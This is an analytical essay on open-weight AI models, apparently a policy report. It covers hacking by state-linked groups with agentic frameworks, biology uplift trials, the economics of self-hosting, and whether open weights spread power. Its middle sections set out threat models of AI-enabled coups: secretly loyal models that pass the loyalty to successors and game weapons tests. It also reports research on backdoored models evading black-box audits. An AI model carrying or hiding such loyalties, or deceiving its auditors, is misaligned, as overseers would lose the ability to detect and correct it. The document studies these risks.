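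It is less clear how much of this depended on published weights, because hackers can use DeepSeek through the company's own service as well as by running a downloaded copy. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the tool's documentation. Some hackers also use closed models. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes one group that used ChatGPT in an attack on a Western think tank and another that used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company.

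Still, hackers appear to prefer less guarded models. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, told NDTV's source that state-linked Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. It said their favorite model was DeepSeek, because it is cheap and fairly capable and has few guardrails against hacking. Western models take much more effort to trick. The firm had seen no attacks using the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. In one of Vapor Panda's break-ins, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Reading that many would cost less than $20 at the price AISI gives for V4-Pro, compared with roughly $1,200 for Claude Opus 4.5.

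Less experienced criminals are interested too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) found people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group told iTnews the ARTEX campaign was a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers. He also said he had seen no evidence of hacking without a human in control. The Greek case supports this, since the agents relied on keys and instructions from a person.

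### What the biology experiments show

The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests of what models know and whether they help people in a laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that, on written tests, models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. On the open-ended questions, they beat the expert baseline by up to 60%. But someone who wants to make a virus also has to handle cells and chemicals, and correct written answers may not be enough to get a beginner through that work.

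*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices do biology work. Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

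The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean AI made success less likely.

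This is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But only four or five people in each group completed the main sequence, so the trial could have missed a smaller effect that would still matter, even a doubling of the success rate. It is also weak evidence about people with some training in biology, who might get stuck less often on basic handwork and have more use for expert advice.

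The larger problem is that the trial's models are out of date. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's o3, one of the leading closed models of mid-2025, scores about 147. Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download from April 2026, scores about 152. The margins of error overlap, and the index measures general ability, not biology. But people can now download models that are probably at least as capable as those in the trial, and the best closed models are well ahead of them. Nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. Until someone does, the result gives us reason to doubt that high test scores translate directly into weapons, but it is not enough to assume that a model released today is safe.

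### Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

Supporters of open weights argue that marginal risk leaves out the benefit to defenders, who also get the model. An industry letter in July 2026 claimed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent system broke into the company's servers by uploading a dataset containing malicious code. The system then stole passwords and keys and moved through several internal networks over a weekend. Hugging Face first tried using leading closed models to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The models refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

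Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare a capable model they can run themselves before an attack.

Krell, a security specialist, has run into similar refusals. He told SC Media that he still uses an older Claude model because the guardrails on newer ones increasingly block legitimate work. The intruding agents, however, ran on closed models that OpenAI was evaluating at the time, as OpenAI (2026) later disclosed. The case shows that an open model was useful to a defender and that closed models can also do harm, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders benefit more from open weights in general.

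Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against guardrails on closed models. A closed developer could have solved the problem by giving Hugging Face's security team vetted access to a less guarded version, if it could approve the team quickly enough. But the passwords would still have left the company, and a small company without such an arrangement might have had to wait for days.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, goes further and says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. This is partly right, because a single repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in Linux. But users still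 have to install the repairs. Henry Papadatos, of the AI risk group SaferAI, replies in the same Next Web article that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

Biology is worse for defenders in this respect. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. A defense would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. A model might help design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions. Giving the model to more vaccine researchers does little to shorten those steps.

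Attackers also face physical obstacles, as the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial found. The balance between attackers and defenders in biology depends heavily on whether models learn to guide people through laboratory work. Such guidance would remove most of the attackers' obstacle but leave most of the defenders' in place. Amodei thinks developers should test for this ability before releasing a model, and he doesn't support a ban on open weights as such.

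### Can society wait for a small disaster?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people worried about open weights should mostly wait. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he accepts that criminals will use open models to do harm. He argues for waiting on political grounds, because people resent making sacrifices to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened but react strongly once a small one has. He therefore thinks advocates should use their limited influence to push for early action only where the first warning would come too late.

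By that standard, he thinks the risk of hacking can be dealt with later. Hacking might cause billions of dollars in damage, but governments would step in long before it destroyed the internet. He makes a similar case for bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists are very bad at it, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. When an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person kills two, he expects the government to panic and restrict everything.

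Alexander raises the main objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the point where AI makes one twice as effective and the point where it makes one a thousand times as effective. There might then be no smaller attack to serve as a warning before a catastrophic one. To use invented numbers, suppose attempts happen once every two years on average and AI takes one year to get from the first point to the second. The chance of no attempt in that year is about 60%.

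He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. More frequent attacks would help his case a good deal, because if attempts became four times as common, the chance of a year without one would fall to about 14%. But nobody knows whether attempts will increase that much. Someone also has to notice that AI was involved, and a model running on the attacker's own laptop leaves no record with a developer.

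His other reply, that hacking alone will get governments' attention, has some support. Ding and Anderson report that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban in October 2026 on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, have since released models with weaker offensive hacking skills. Governments and companies can evidently act before hackers bring down the internet, though Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing is at least partly protecting a strategic asset. A rule written to stop hacking might also do nothing about biological risks.

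Another problem with Alexander's plan is that a ban can't recall weights people have already downloaded. He assumes that the first small disaster will come while the published models are still only mildly dangerous. But Chinese hackers chose DeepSeek over stronger open models because it was cheap. If a bioterrorist also used a cheap or familiar model, much more capable ones might already be available when the government reacted. Waiting is a reasonable risk for hacking, because most of the damage can be repaired. For biology, waiting works only if somebody attempts an attack and fails to kill many people before anyone publishes a model that could have made the attack succeed.

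## How could a few people with sole access to an unguarded model gain political power?

A few people could gain political power with an unguarded model if it did the work of the thousands of people rulers now need, any of whom can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They conclude that a small group, or even one person, could overthrow the government of an established democracy using AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They say such AI would have to be far more advanced than the AI of April 2025.

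### Why rulers need other people

In a military coup, officers seize power by using or threatening military force. In an executive coup, a head of state who took office legally weakens the courts, the legislature and other checks until nothing restrains him. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Davidson gives the example of an executive coup in Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades.

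The leaders of a military coup don't need most of the army on their side. Davidson relies on a book by Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers don't want to fight each other and therefore back whichever side they expect to win. So the plotters seize a radio station, announce that they have already won, and hope nobody contradicts them. They also commonly call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present supports the coup, expecting that nobody will object.

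But the plotters need people to go along with them, including after the coup. In Ghana, Davidson says, a military government became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely even attempt a coup, because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove a leader's need for other people's cooperation. A leader with robots that fight as well as soldiers doesn't need the soldiers' support. If AI does the civil service's work, no official can leak an order or resign over it, and if AI does most other jobs, a general strike won't hurt the leader much. He could eventually replace even the allies who helped him take power.

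All this assumes that armies will automate their fighting, which they tend to be cautious about. Forethought expects competition between countries, or a war, to overcome that caution. It adds that the whole army need not be automated, because a few battalions have often been enough for a coup. On AXRP, Davidson says a plotter might need only 10% of the forces if the other 90% did nothing. That is plausible if the other 90% are machines programmed to stay out of a constitutional crisis. Human soldiers might be less passive, because in Singh's account they hold back to avoid killing their comrades, and they may not mind destroying robots.

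### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Forethought names three things that would make a coup easier: AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to powerful AI.

Military robots could come to openly obey a head of state without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival country is threatening it. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Existing military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. A head of state who wanted the robots to obey him could say he was only asking for the usual arrangement.

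Forethought thinks a secretly loyal model would most likely be loyal to an executive at a leading AI company. Suppose Heron's successors do most of the company's research. The chief executive could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to the one after it. Eventually one of these models might help design weapons. Even careful testing by the army might then miss the loyalty, because the models that designed the weapons would also have worked on getting them through the tests.

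Exclusive access to an unguarded model could be dangerous even if the army and the government never adopted such AI. A group whose model was far better at hacking than anyone else's could take over the army's existing weapons. If the model was far better at weapons research, the group could build its own weapons in an automated factory, with no workers to report it. A politician whose model was far better at strategy could use it to win elections and find legal ways around the courts.

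Exclusive access and secret loyalties can each lead to the other. Someone with exclusive access to the best research model could hide a loyalty in a model too well for outsiders to find. A secretly loyal model could also perform poorly for everyone except the person it serves, which would give that person exclusive access to its real abilities.

Competition between developers is an obstacle because a second company with an equally good model would end exclusive access. Davidson accepts that even two independent companies would help a great deal. Each could check the other's models for secret loyalties, and an army could use one company's system to steer a robot and the other's to shut it down if needed. But Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and thinks the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead. A government might also merge the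 leading projects into one.

For a few people to have sole access to such a powerful model, AI progress would have to accelerate so much that rivals couldn't catch up. That hadn't happened by 2026. The jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw that April came from two companies' models, and open-weight models were only months behind.

### What refusals would stop

If the chief executive asked Heron to break into the army's drone network, the guarded version would refuse but the helpful-only version would comply. If he had the only copy of the helpful-only version, it would hardly matter that millions of people could use the guarded one. Robot soldiers that, like the guarded Heron, refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human soldiers now provide by disobeying them.

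Training models to obey the law would not be enough, though. Forethought notes that putting a secret loyalty into a model may be legal, so developers would have to train models separately to refuse to do it. Many steps towards an executive coup are also legal individually. A president could use AI to write better campaign messages, or to exercise powers that the government has always had but never had the staff to use. A model that saw only one request at a time might not detect the pattern, so the report also recommends that people review records of use over many sessions.

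In a constitutional crisis, the president and the legislature may each claim that the law is on their side. Developers could train models to accept the supreme court's interpretation, but then the judges could stage a coup. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggests that law-abiding AI could instead make states too stable. The United States, for example, began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson concedes the point and says that automating an army means deciding beforehand, deliberately or by default, whom it will support in a constitutional crisis.

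### A company chief, a head of state and a general

The head of an AI company already has access to the model months before the public does, and he may be able to demand an unguarded version without monitoring by saying that it will make him more productive. The model can do the work of researchers and hackers without reporting him. He still lacks soldiers, legal authority and public acceptance as a ruler.

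Arms manufacturers are in a similar position, but Davidson knows of none that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He thinks this is because they would need soldiers to operate the weapons and rival suppliers to join in. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would have no rivals to persuade. In Forethought's most extreme scenario, a company automates its own workforce, builds factories and robots on a huge scale, and uses them to make drones when the government tries to break it up.

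Davidson has doubts about this route. He tells AXRP that an automated army would use hundreds of different AI systems, and that it might be impossible to make them all secretly loyal to one company. Military contractors would review the designs, and the army would already be looking for foreign sabotage. If someone kept a copy of a secretly loyal model, a better test could expose the plot five years later.

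Filan suggests another deterrent, which is that a chief executive who has taught a model to hide its loyalties should worry that it is hiding some from him. Davidson replies that the company could have better tests than outside auditors, and that executives who aren't very worried about their models will deploy them widely anyway. The chief executive would still need those tests to work, because a mistake could leave the model in charge instead of him.

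A head of state has the legal authority and public standing that the company chief lacks, and can do much of this openly. He can say that the armed forces, including their robots, should obey their commander-in-chief. AI officials and soldiers would carry out his orders without objecting. Davidson thinks he wouldn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because getting control of the robots is an obvious plan.

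He lacks the model, which he has to buy or demand from a company, and the consent of institutions that can resist him. Courts can block the plan, legislators can refuse to pay for it, and officers can object. In Forethought's scenario, judges under pressure allow a popular president to replace government staff, and he does so despite an outcry and mass resignations. This is possible, but several institutions have to give in before the AI is in place. That is their best chance to stop him, because a court can't make him comply once he has an obedient robot army. Davidson thinks fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, are at much greater risk because their leaders have already removed many of the checks.

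A general already commands troops, but not enough to defeat the rest of the army. In another scenario from the report, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser for strategy. A few officers cleared to use the best hacking model break into the adviser and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support. Coup plotters have seized radio stations for the same purpose. The plan doesn't require robot soldiers, but it fails if commanders phone each other to check. The general would also need civilians to accept his government afterwards, unless AI could replace them too.

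### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose one group has a model six months before anyone else has its equal. Suppose also that the length of task a model can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. The group's advantage is then:

*2^(6 ÷ 4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8*

If the best model available to everyone else can do an eight-hour task, the group's model could do a 16-hour task with a four-month lead, or one of about 23 hours with a six-month lead. If automated research made task length double every month, a six-month lead would let the group's model do tasks 64 times as long as everyone else's could. Forethought therefore worries that a delay of a few months before release could come to matter much more than it does now.

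Being able to do tasks 2.8 times as long doesn't give a group 2.8 times as much political power, because the value of that lead depends on the obstacle. The lead could be decisive if breaking into the drone network is a 20-hour task, which only this group can do, but it may be almost useless against a general who won't cooperate. The number of copies matters too, because a thousand copies of a slightly weaker model may get more done than one copy of the best.

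AI may also improve more slowly at political strategy than at the tasks in this calculation. Davidson tells AXRP that he expects AI to become good at it later than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer and use it for training. A six-month lead also lasts only six months if rivals keep up their pace. That may be long enough to steal a secret or hack a network, but it is very little time to persuade an army to buy robots.

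### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

To test how well auditors can find secret loyalties, researchers have begun training them into models on purpose. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, to favor a particular politician. They trained the models to encourage users to act, even violently, on extreme views when doing so would help the politician, and to behave normally otherwise.

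The training data included conversations in which the model should refuse because the user showed no such views or the politician was a different one. The finished models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5% of conversations without the trigger, and at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through conversation alone, using five methods that included questioning the models directly and writing the beginning of an answer for them to finish. They also used Petri, an AI agent that automates audits. When the auditor didn't know which politician the model favored, the five methods found nothing, even if the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician, the best result was 17%, from direct questions to the medium-sized model.

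Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset and rated how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the worst rating were poisoned. When only one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was. The numbers are small, but a single suspicious conversation can be enough to start an investigation. However, an executive who plants a loyalty may also decide what data the auditors see, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more skilled attacker could make the data look harmless.

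The experiment also shows that such loyalties are still limited. The researchers needed fewer than 1,000 examples to teach a model to say a fixed phrase in response to a password, but about 60,000 to teach it the loyalty. Even then, the loyalty appeared less reliably when Petri ran the conversation. None of the models made plans on the politician's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say in *AI Integrity* that current models are not yet capable enough to scheme for someone across many situations, but might be soon.

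*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviors. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat, and in 58% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

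Those figures are averages over all 14 behaviors, and flattery is easier to notice than a loyalty that appears only when a particular country comes up. The results also depended heavily on the training method. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also had the tougher training against confessing.

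Examining a model's internal activity may help, although tools that did this were less useful to Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator than the best conversational tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an earlier success by MacDiarmid and colleagues with a model that behaved normally when the year was 2023 and harmfully when it was 2024. A simple statistical test of that activity detected the hidden behavior, even though the researchers had built the test without examples of the behavior or its trigger. Nobody yet knows whether this would work on a model whose makers had trained it to evade such tests.

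A secret loyalty has to benefit someone, so auditors can test for particular suspects. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, argues that this makes the problem easier to tackle than a model that develops bad aims by accident. But the search can be long. With 50 suspects, 100 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 100,000 conversations.

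*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the position paper, also describes a real case. In July 2025, users could see Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looking up Musk's opinions before it answered some political questions. The case shows that a widely used model can favor its owner's views without users being told. xAI said it hadn't intended the behavior. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty, which someone has to create on purpose.

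### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but he called the number "very made up" and gave no date by which it might happen. He thinks it likely that a few companies will develop superintelligent AI, that their leaders or the government will control it, and that those people will want somewhat more power. He is less sure that anyone will go as far as planting a secret loyalty, or that the plan will work. He suggested giving two such uncertain steps a 40% chance each.

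Multiplying those two gives 16%. Davidson didn't put numbers on the more likely steps, but if there were a 60% chance that all of them happened, the result would be about 10%. Small changes in the guesses change this result a lot. If the two uncertain steps had a 25% chance each, it would fall to about 4%, and at 60% each it would rise to about 22%. Davidson wondered whether 10% was too low, because a coup could come from either a company or the government.

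He also ranks AI-enabled coups above AI-enabled bioterrorism as a danger, partly because many people want more power and very few want to kill everyone. That argument about motives is reasonable, but a coup leader would have to stay ahead of rival developers, obtain weapons and overcome every institution that could stop him, whereas a bioterrorist might need only one capable model and a laboratory.

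## Does publishing weights spread power?

Publishing weights spreads some kinds of power. People who hold a copy no longer depend on the developer's prices, rules or goodwill, and the developer can't change how their copy responds. But they still need chips to run it on a large scale, and whoever has the best model can still use it before others do.

### The case for independence

Suppose a newspaper uses Heron through the developer's API to search leaked documents. The developer can raise the price, withdraw the version the newspaper relies on, add a filter that blocks questions about leaks, or close the account. It might do so to please a politician whom the documents embarrass. If the newspaper runs Heron on its own machines, the developer can't do any of these things or see the documents.

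AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls the alternative to publishing weights "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies would have to automate their work with models they could only rent from a handful of companies.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made an early version of the political argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to a proposal to license the developers of the most powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm. In his view, a government that wants such a guarantee for AI must therefore deny the public access to the models and limit them to a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The staff of a few companies would still have the full models, which can do far more.

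Howard expected people who wanted power to try to get access to such models. They could steal the weights, train their own model, which he thought cost about $100 million, or get jobs at the companies and government departments that controlled access. He also feared that if people got most of their information through one company's secret model, the company could shape what they believed. Since insiders can use a full model to help build the next one, he expected their lead to grow.

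Howard was right about the difference between the full model and the public service, which developers' helpful-only models now illustrate. His case against licensing is weaker, because a government can reduce misuse without guaranteeing that it never happens. His point about insiders also counts against his remedy. If a company uses its best model to build a better one, publishing last year's model won't stop it from pulling ahead.

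### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, American officials discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging officials not to restrict open models prematurely. Constantin (2026) reported that day in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Microsoft and Meta had signed it but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Microsoft's later copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text and more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX, AMD and Intel, but not Anthropic.

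The signatories argue that start-ups and universities can build on open weights without training a model from scratch, and that customers can keep their own data and avoid being locked into one supplier. They expect more competition in chips and cloud services as well as in models. They say that if everyone relied on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure, and outsiders might not be able to detect a failure. They concede that a developer can't control weights after publishing them.

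Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". Both sides want narrow rules on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They disagree about safety. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that they help defenders more than attackers.

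The signatories fear that a few companies will control a technology everyone needs. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks open weights make no difference to this danger, because a government could do that with a model it trained in secret. He wants to keep advanced chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and test all sufficiently capable models before release. He doesn't answer the signatories' argument about single points of failure, although his company sells some of the models they have in mind.

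The signatories' argument about inspection is only partly convincing. With the weights, a researcher can run any number of tests without asking the developer or risking an account ban. AI Frontiers suggests regulators could check whether a model repeats foreign propaganda or puts hidden flaws into the code it writes. But auditors with this access can still miss hidden behaviors, as happened in the AuditBench tests. Inspecting a published model also reveals little about a newer one the company uses internally.

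### What the parties sell

Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post Takes On Washington's Chinese AI* reports his view that wider use of capable models, open or closed, increases demand for those chips.

*25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains why other signatories also stand to gain. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, but it also rents out computing power for open models and doesn't want to depend on one closed supplier. Meta can undercut rivals' subscriptions by giving models away. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that mostly can't afford to train large models. Nvidia itself plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, partly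 to keep developers on its hardware.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and in July both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of nearly $1 trillion. A free model that is almost as good makes their prices harder to justify. OpenAI gave up little by signing the letter, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights.

Amodei conceded, against his commercial interest, that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. But the limits he wants on chips and distillation would slow his Chinese competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many of the AI companies' fears about safety are genuine, but that governments shouldn't let them form a "safety cartel".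 The same caution makes sense for a chip company's views on open models.

### Who can run Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's model description, *Kimi K3*. At roughly half a byte each, they should take up about 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1.56 terabytes in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026).

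K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts, so the operator has to keep all of them loaded on the chips. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, estimates that K3 needs at least 1,680 gigabytes of chip memory.

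An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so 12 of them would barely be enough. They come in machines of eight, which means buying two machines. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, puts the price of one at about $370,000, or $740,000 for the pair, before electricity and staff. Renting the 16 chips at the median price costs:

*16 chips × $4.29 an hour × 730 hours ≈ $50,100 a month*

Featherless sells hosting, so it has a reason to make self-hosting look expensive. But vLLM also recommends two H200 machines, and Hyperstack's own test came to a similar price. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older chips for $64 an hour, which works out to about $1,500 a day or $47,000 a month. That price was for spare capacity that the cloud company could take back at any time.

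Even the cheaper ways to run K3 are impractical for most people. The smallest compressed version fills 466 gigabytes, while the largest gaming cards hold 32 gigabytes each. The compression also makes the model much worse. One user on Hugging Face's forum estimated that a cluster of 16 small Nvidia machines would cost about $100,000. Featherless calculates that running K3 from ordinary computer memory would produce at most 11 tokens a second, and fewer in practice.

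A bank, a university, a government ministry or a successful criminal gang can therefore run K3 privately. A local newspaper could perhaps rent the chips for a few days to work through a leak, though it would depend on a cloud company. Most households and small organizations can't run K3, so they need either a much smaller model or a hosting service such as Featherless, which sells $50 of credits a month.

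People who use a hosting service still depend on a supplier that can refuse their requests or close their accounts. But other companies can host the same weights, so customers can switch suppliers without changing models. Open weights therefore give most people who will never own the hardware a choice of suppliers, as the signatories say, but not the independence of having a private copy. Switching would help them much less if all the hosts had to apply the same government's rules.

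### A copy doesn't train the next model

A developer needs skilled researchers, training data, code and a great many chips to make a better model than K3. People who download K3 can fine-tune it or use its answers to train a smaller model, which may be all a business needs. The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and to pay for shared datasets, so they evidently don't think published weights are enough.

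Howard hoped that volunteers could train large models together by linking their gaming computers over the internet. Just holding one copy of the weights of a model the size of K3 would take 49 of the largest gaming cards (1,560 GB ÷ 32 GB per card), and training takes far more memory than running a model. Volunteers may be able to train smaller models this way, but that won't let them compete with a leading developer.

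Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up. Amodei says it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American leaders but not level with them. That is roughly the gap between open and closed models, and during those months the leading developers can use abilities that nobody else has, including to build the next model. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss for release partly because it was behind the company's closed models, and that GPT-5 came out two days later. Even a developer that publishes its best model can use it before anybody else does, during training and testing.

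Developers can also stop publishing weights. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times by January 2026. By then, Alibaba had begun keeping some of its strongest models closed, starting with Qwen3-Max in September 2025. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that in November 2026 the company released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without the weights. Alibaba promised smaller open models soon, though TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* notes that it gave no sizes, license or date.

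Jordamøn attributes the change to money. Alibaba wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years, and free models attract developers who may later pay for its cloud services. Once it has those developers, it has less reason to give away its best model.

Everyone who downloaded an older Qwen model can keep using it, but it won't improve by itself. Suppose again that the length of task the best models can do doubles every four months. A model that matched the best at its release would, a year later, be limited to tasks one-eighth as long as those the new best models could do. Its holders could switch to another company's open model, if one were still available. AI Frontiers, which strongly favors open release, concedes that perhaps only a few rich companies will be able to train such models, and that they may share them only for a time.

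### Dependence between countries

On 12 June 2026, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's guardrails. Anthropic couldn't easily apply the rule to foreigners alone, so it withdrew both models for everyone. They were unavailable for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the episode showed other countries that Washington could cut them off at will, and that those countries may turn to Chinese AI instead.

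A foreign ministry running a Chinese open model on its own computers would still have had access to it during those three weeks. Beijing couldn't have switched that copy off either. In this respect, a Chinese open model is safer to depend on than an American service, and an American open model would be just as safe.

A ministry that uses Chinese weights still depends on Chinese companies for the next model, and Alibaba's decision shows how quickly those companies can change course. China has also proposed export limits of its own. According to Jordamøn, a US congressional commission warned in March 2026 that Chinese open models attract developers and then lock them into Chinese cloud services. The ministry could avoid this lock-in by running the weights on domestic servers.

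Hidden behavior in the weights would be harder to rule out, and a ministry couldn't be sure there was none even after testing the model. Huang told Axios that many fears about back doors in Chinese models are a misconception, and he may be right. The ministry could compare answers from models made in several countries, which would at least make a single developer's influence easier to notice.

The ministry would need chips as well. vLLM's guide recommends chips from Nvidia and AMD, both American companies, for K3. A country that replaced American AI services with Chinese weights could still need the US government's permission to buy the hardware. A government could easily afford two machines, but it would need thousands to provide AI to its whole civil service.

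Authoritarian governments can download the weights too. AI Frontiers acknowledges that the developer of a closed model can suspend users such as China's People's Liberation Army. Nobody can suspend a government that has its own copy. Publication probably makes little difference to China, whose companies already build models nearly as good as the best, but it matters more to a dictatorship with no AI industry of its own, which might otherwise have to ask a foreign company for help with surveillance.

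Such surveillance needn't be expensive. Suppose ten million people each write 3,000 tokens of messages a day, or 30 billion tokens altogether. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, so reading every message would cost $45,000 a day, or about $16 million a year. A government running an open model on its own chips would pay a different amount, but no supplier could refuse the work. The dissidents could download the same weights, but they wouldn't have access to everyone's messages or the money to process them.

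### Control of information and control of computing power

Open weights are a good answer to Howard's fear that one company could control what people learn. If Heron's developer instructed its own service to favor one candidate in an election, newspapers and opposition parties could run their own copies without that instruction, compare the answers, and publish the differences. If the developer had trained the bias into the weights, these groups could try to remove it with further training. The developer could still influence everyone who kept using its app, which might be most voters, but the bias would be easier to catch.

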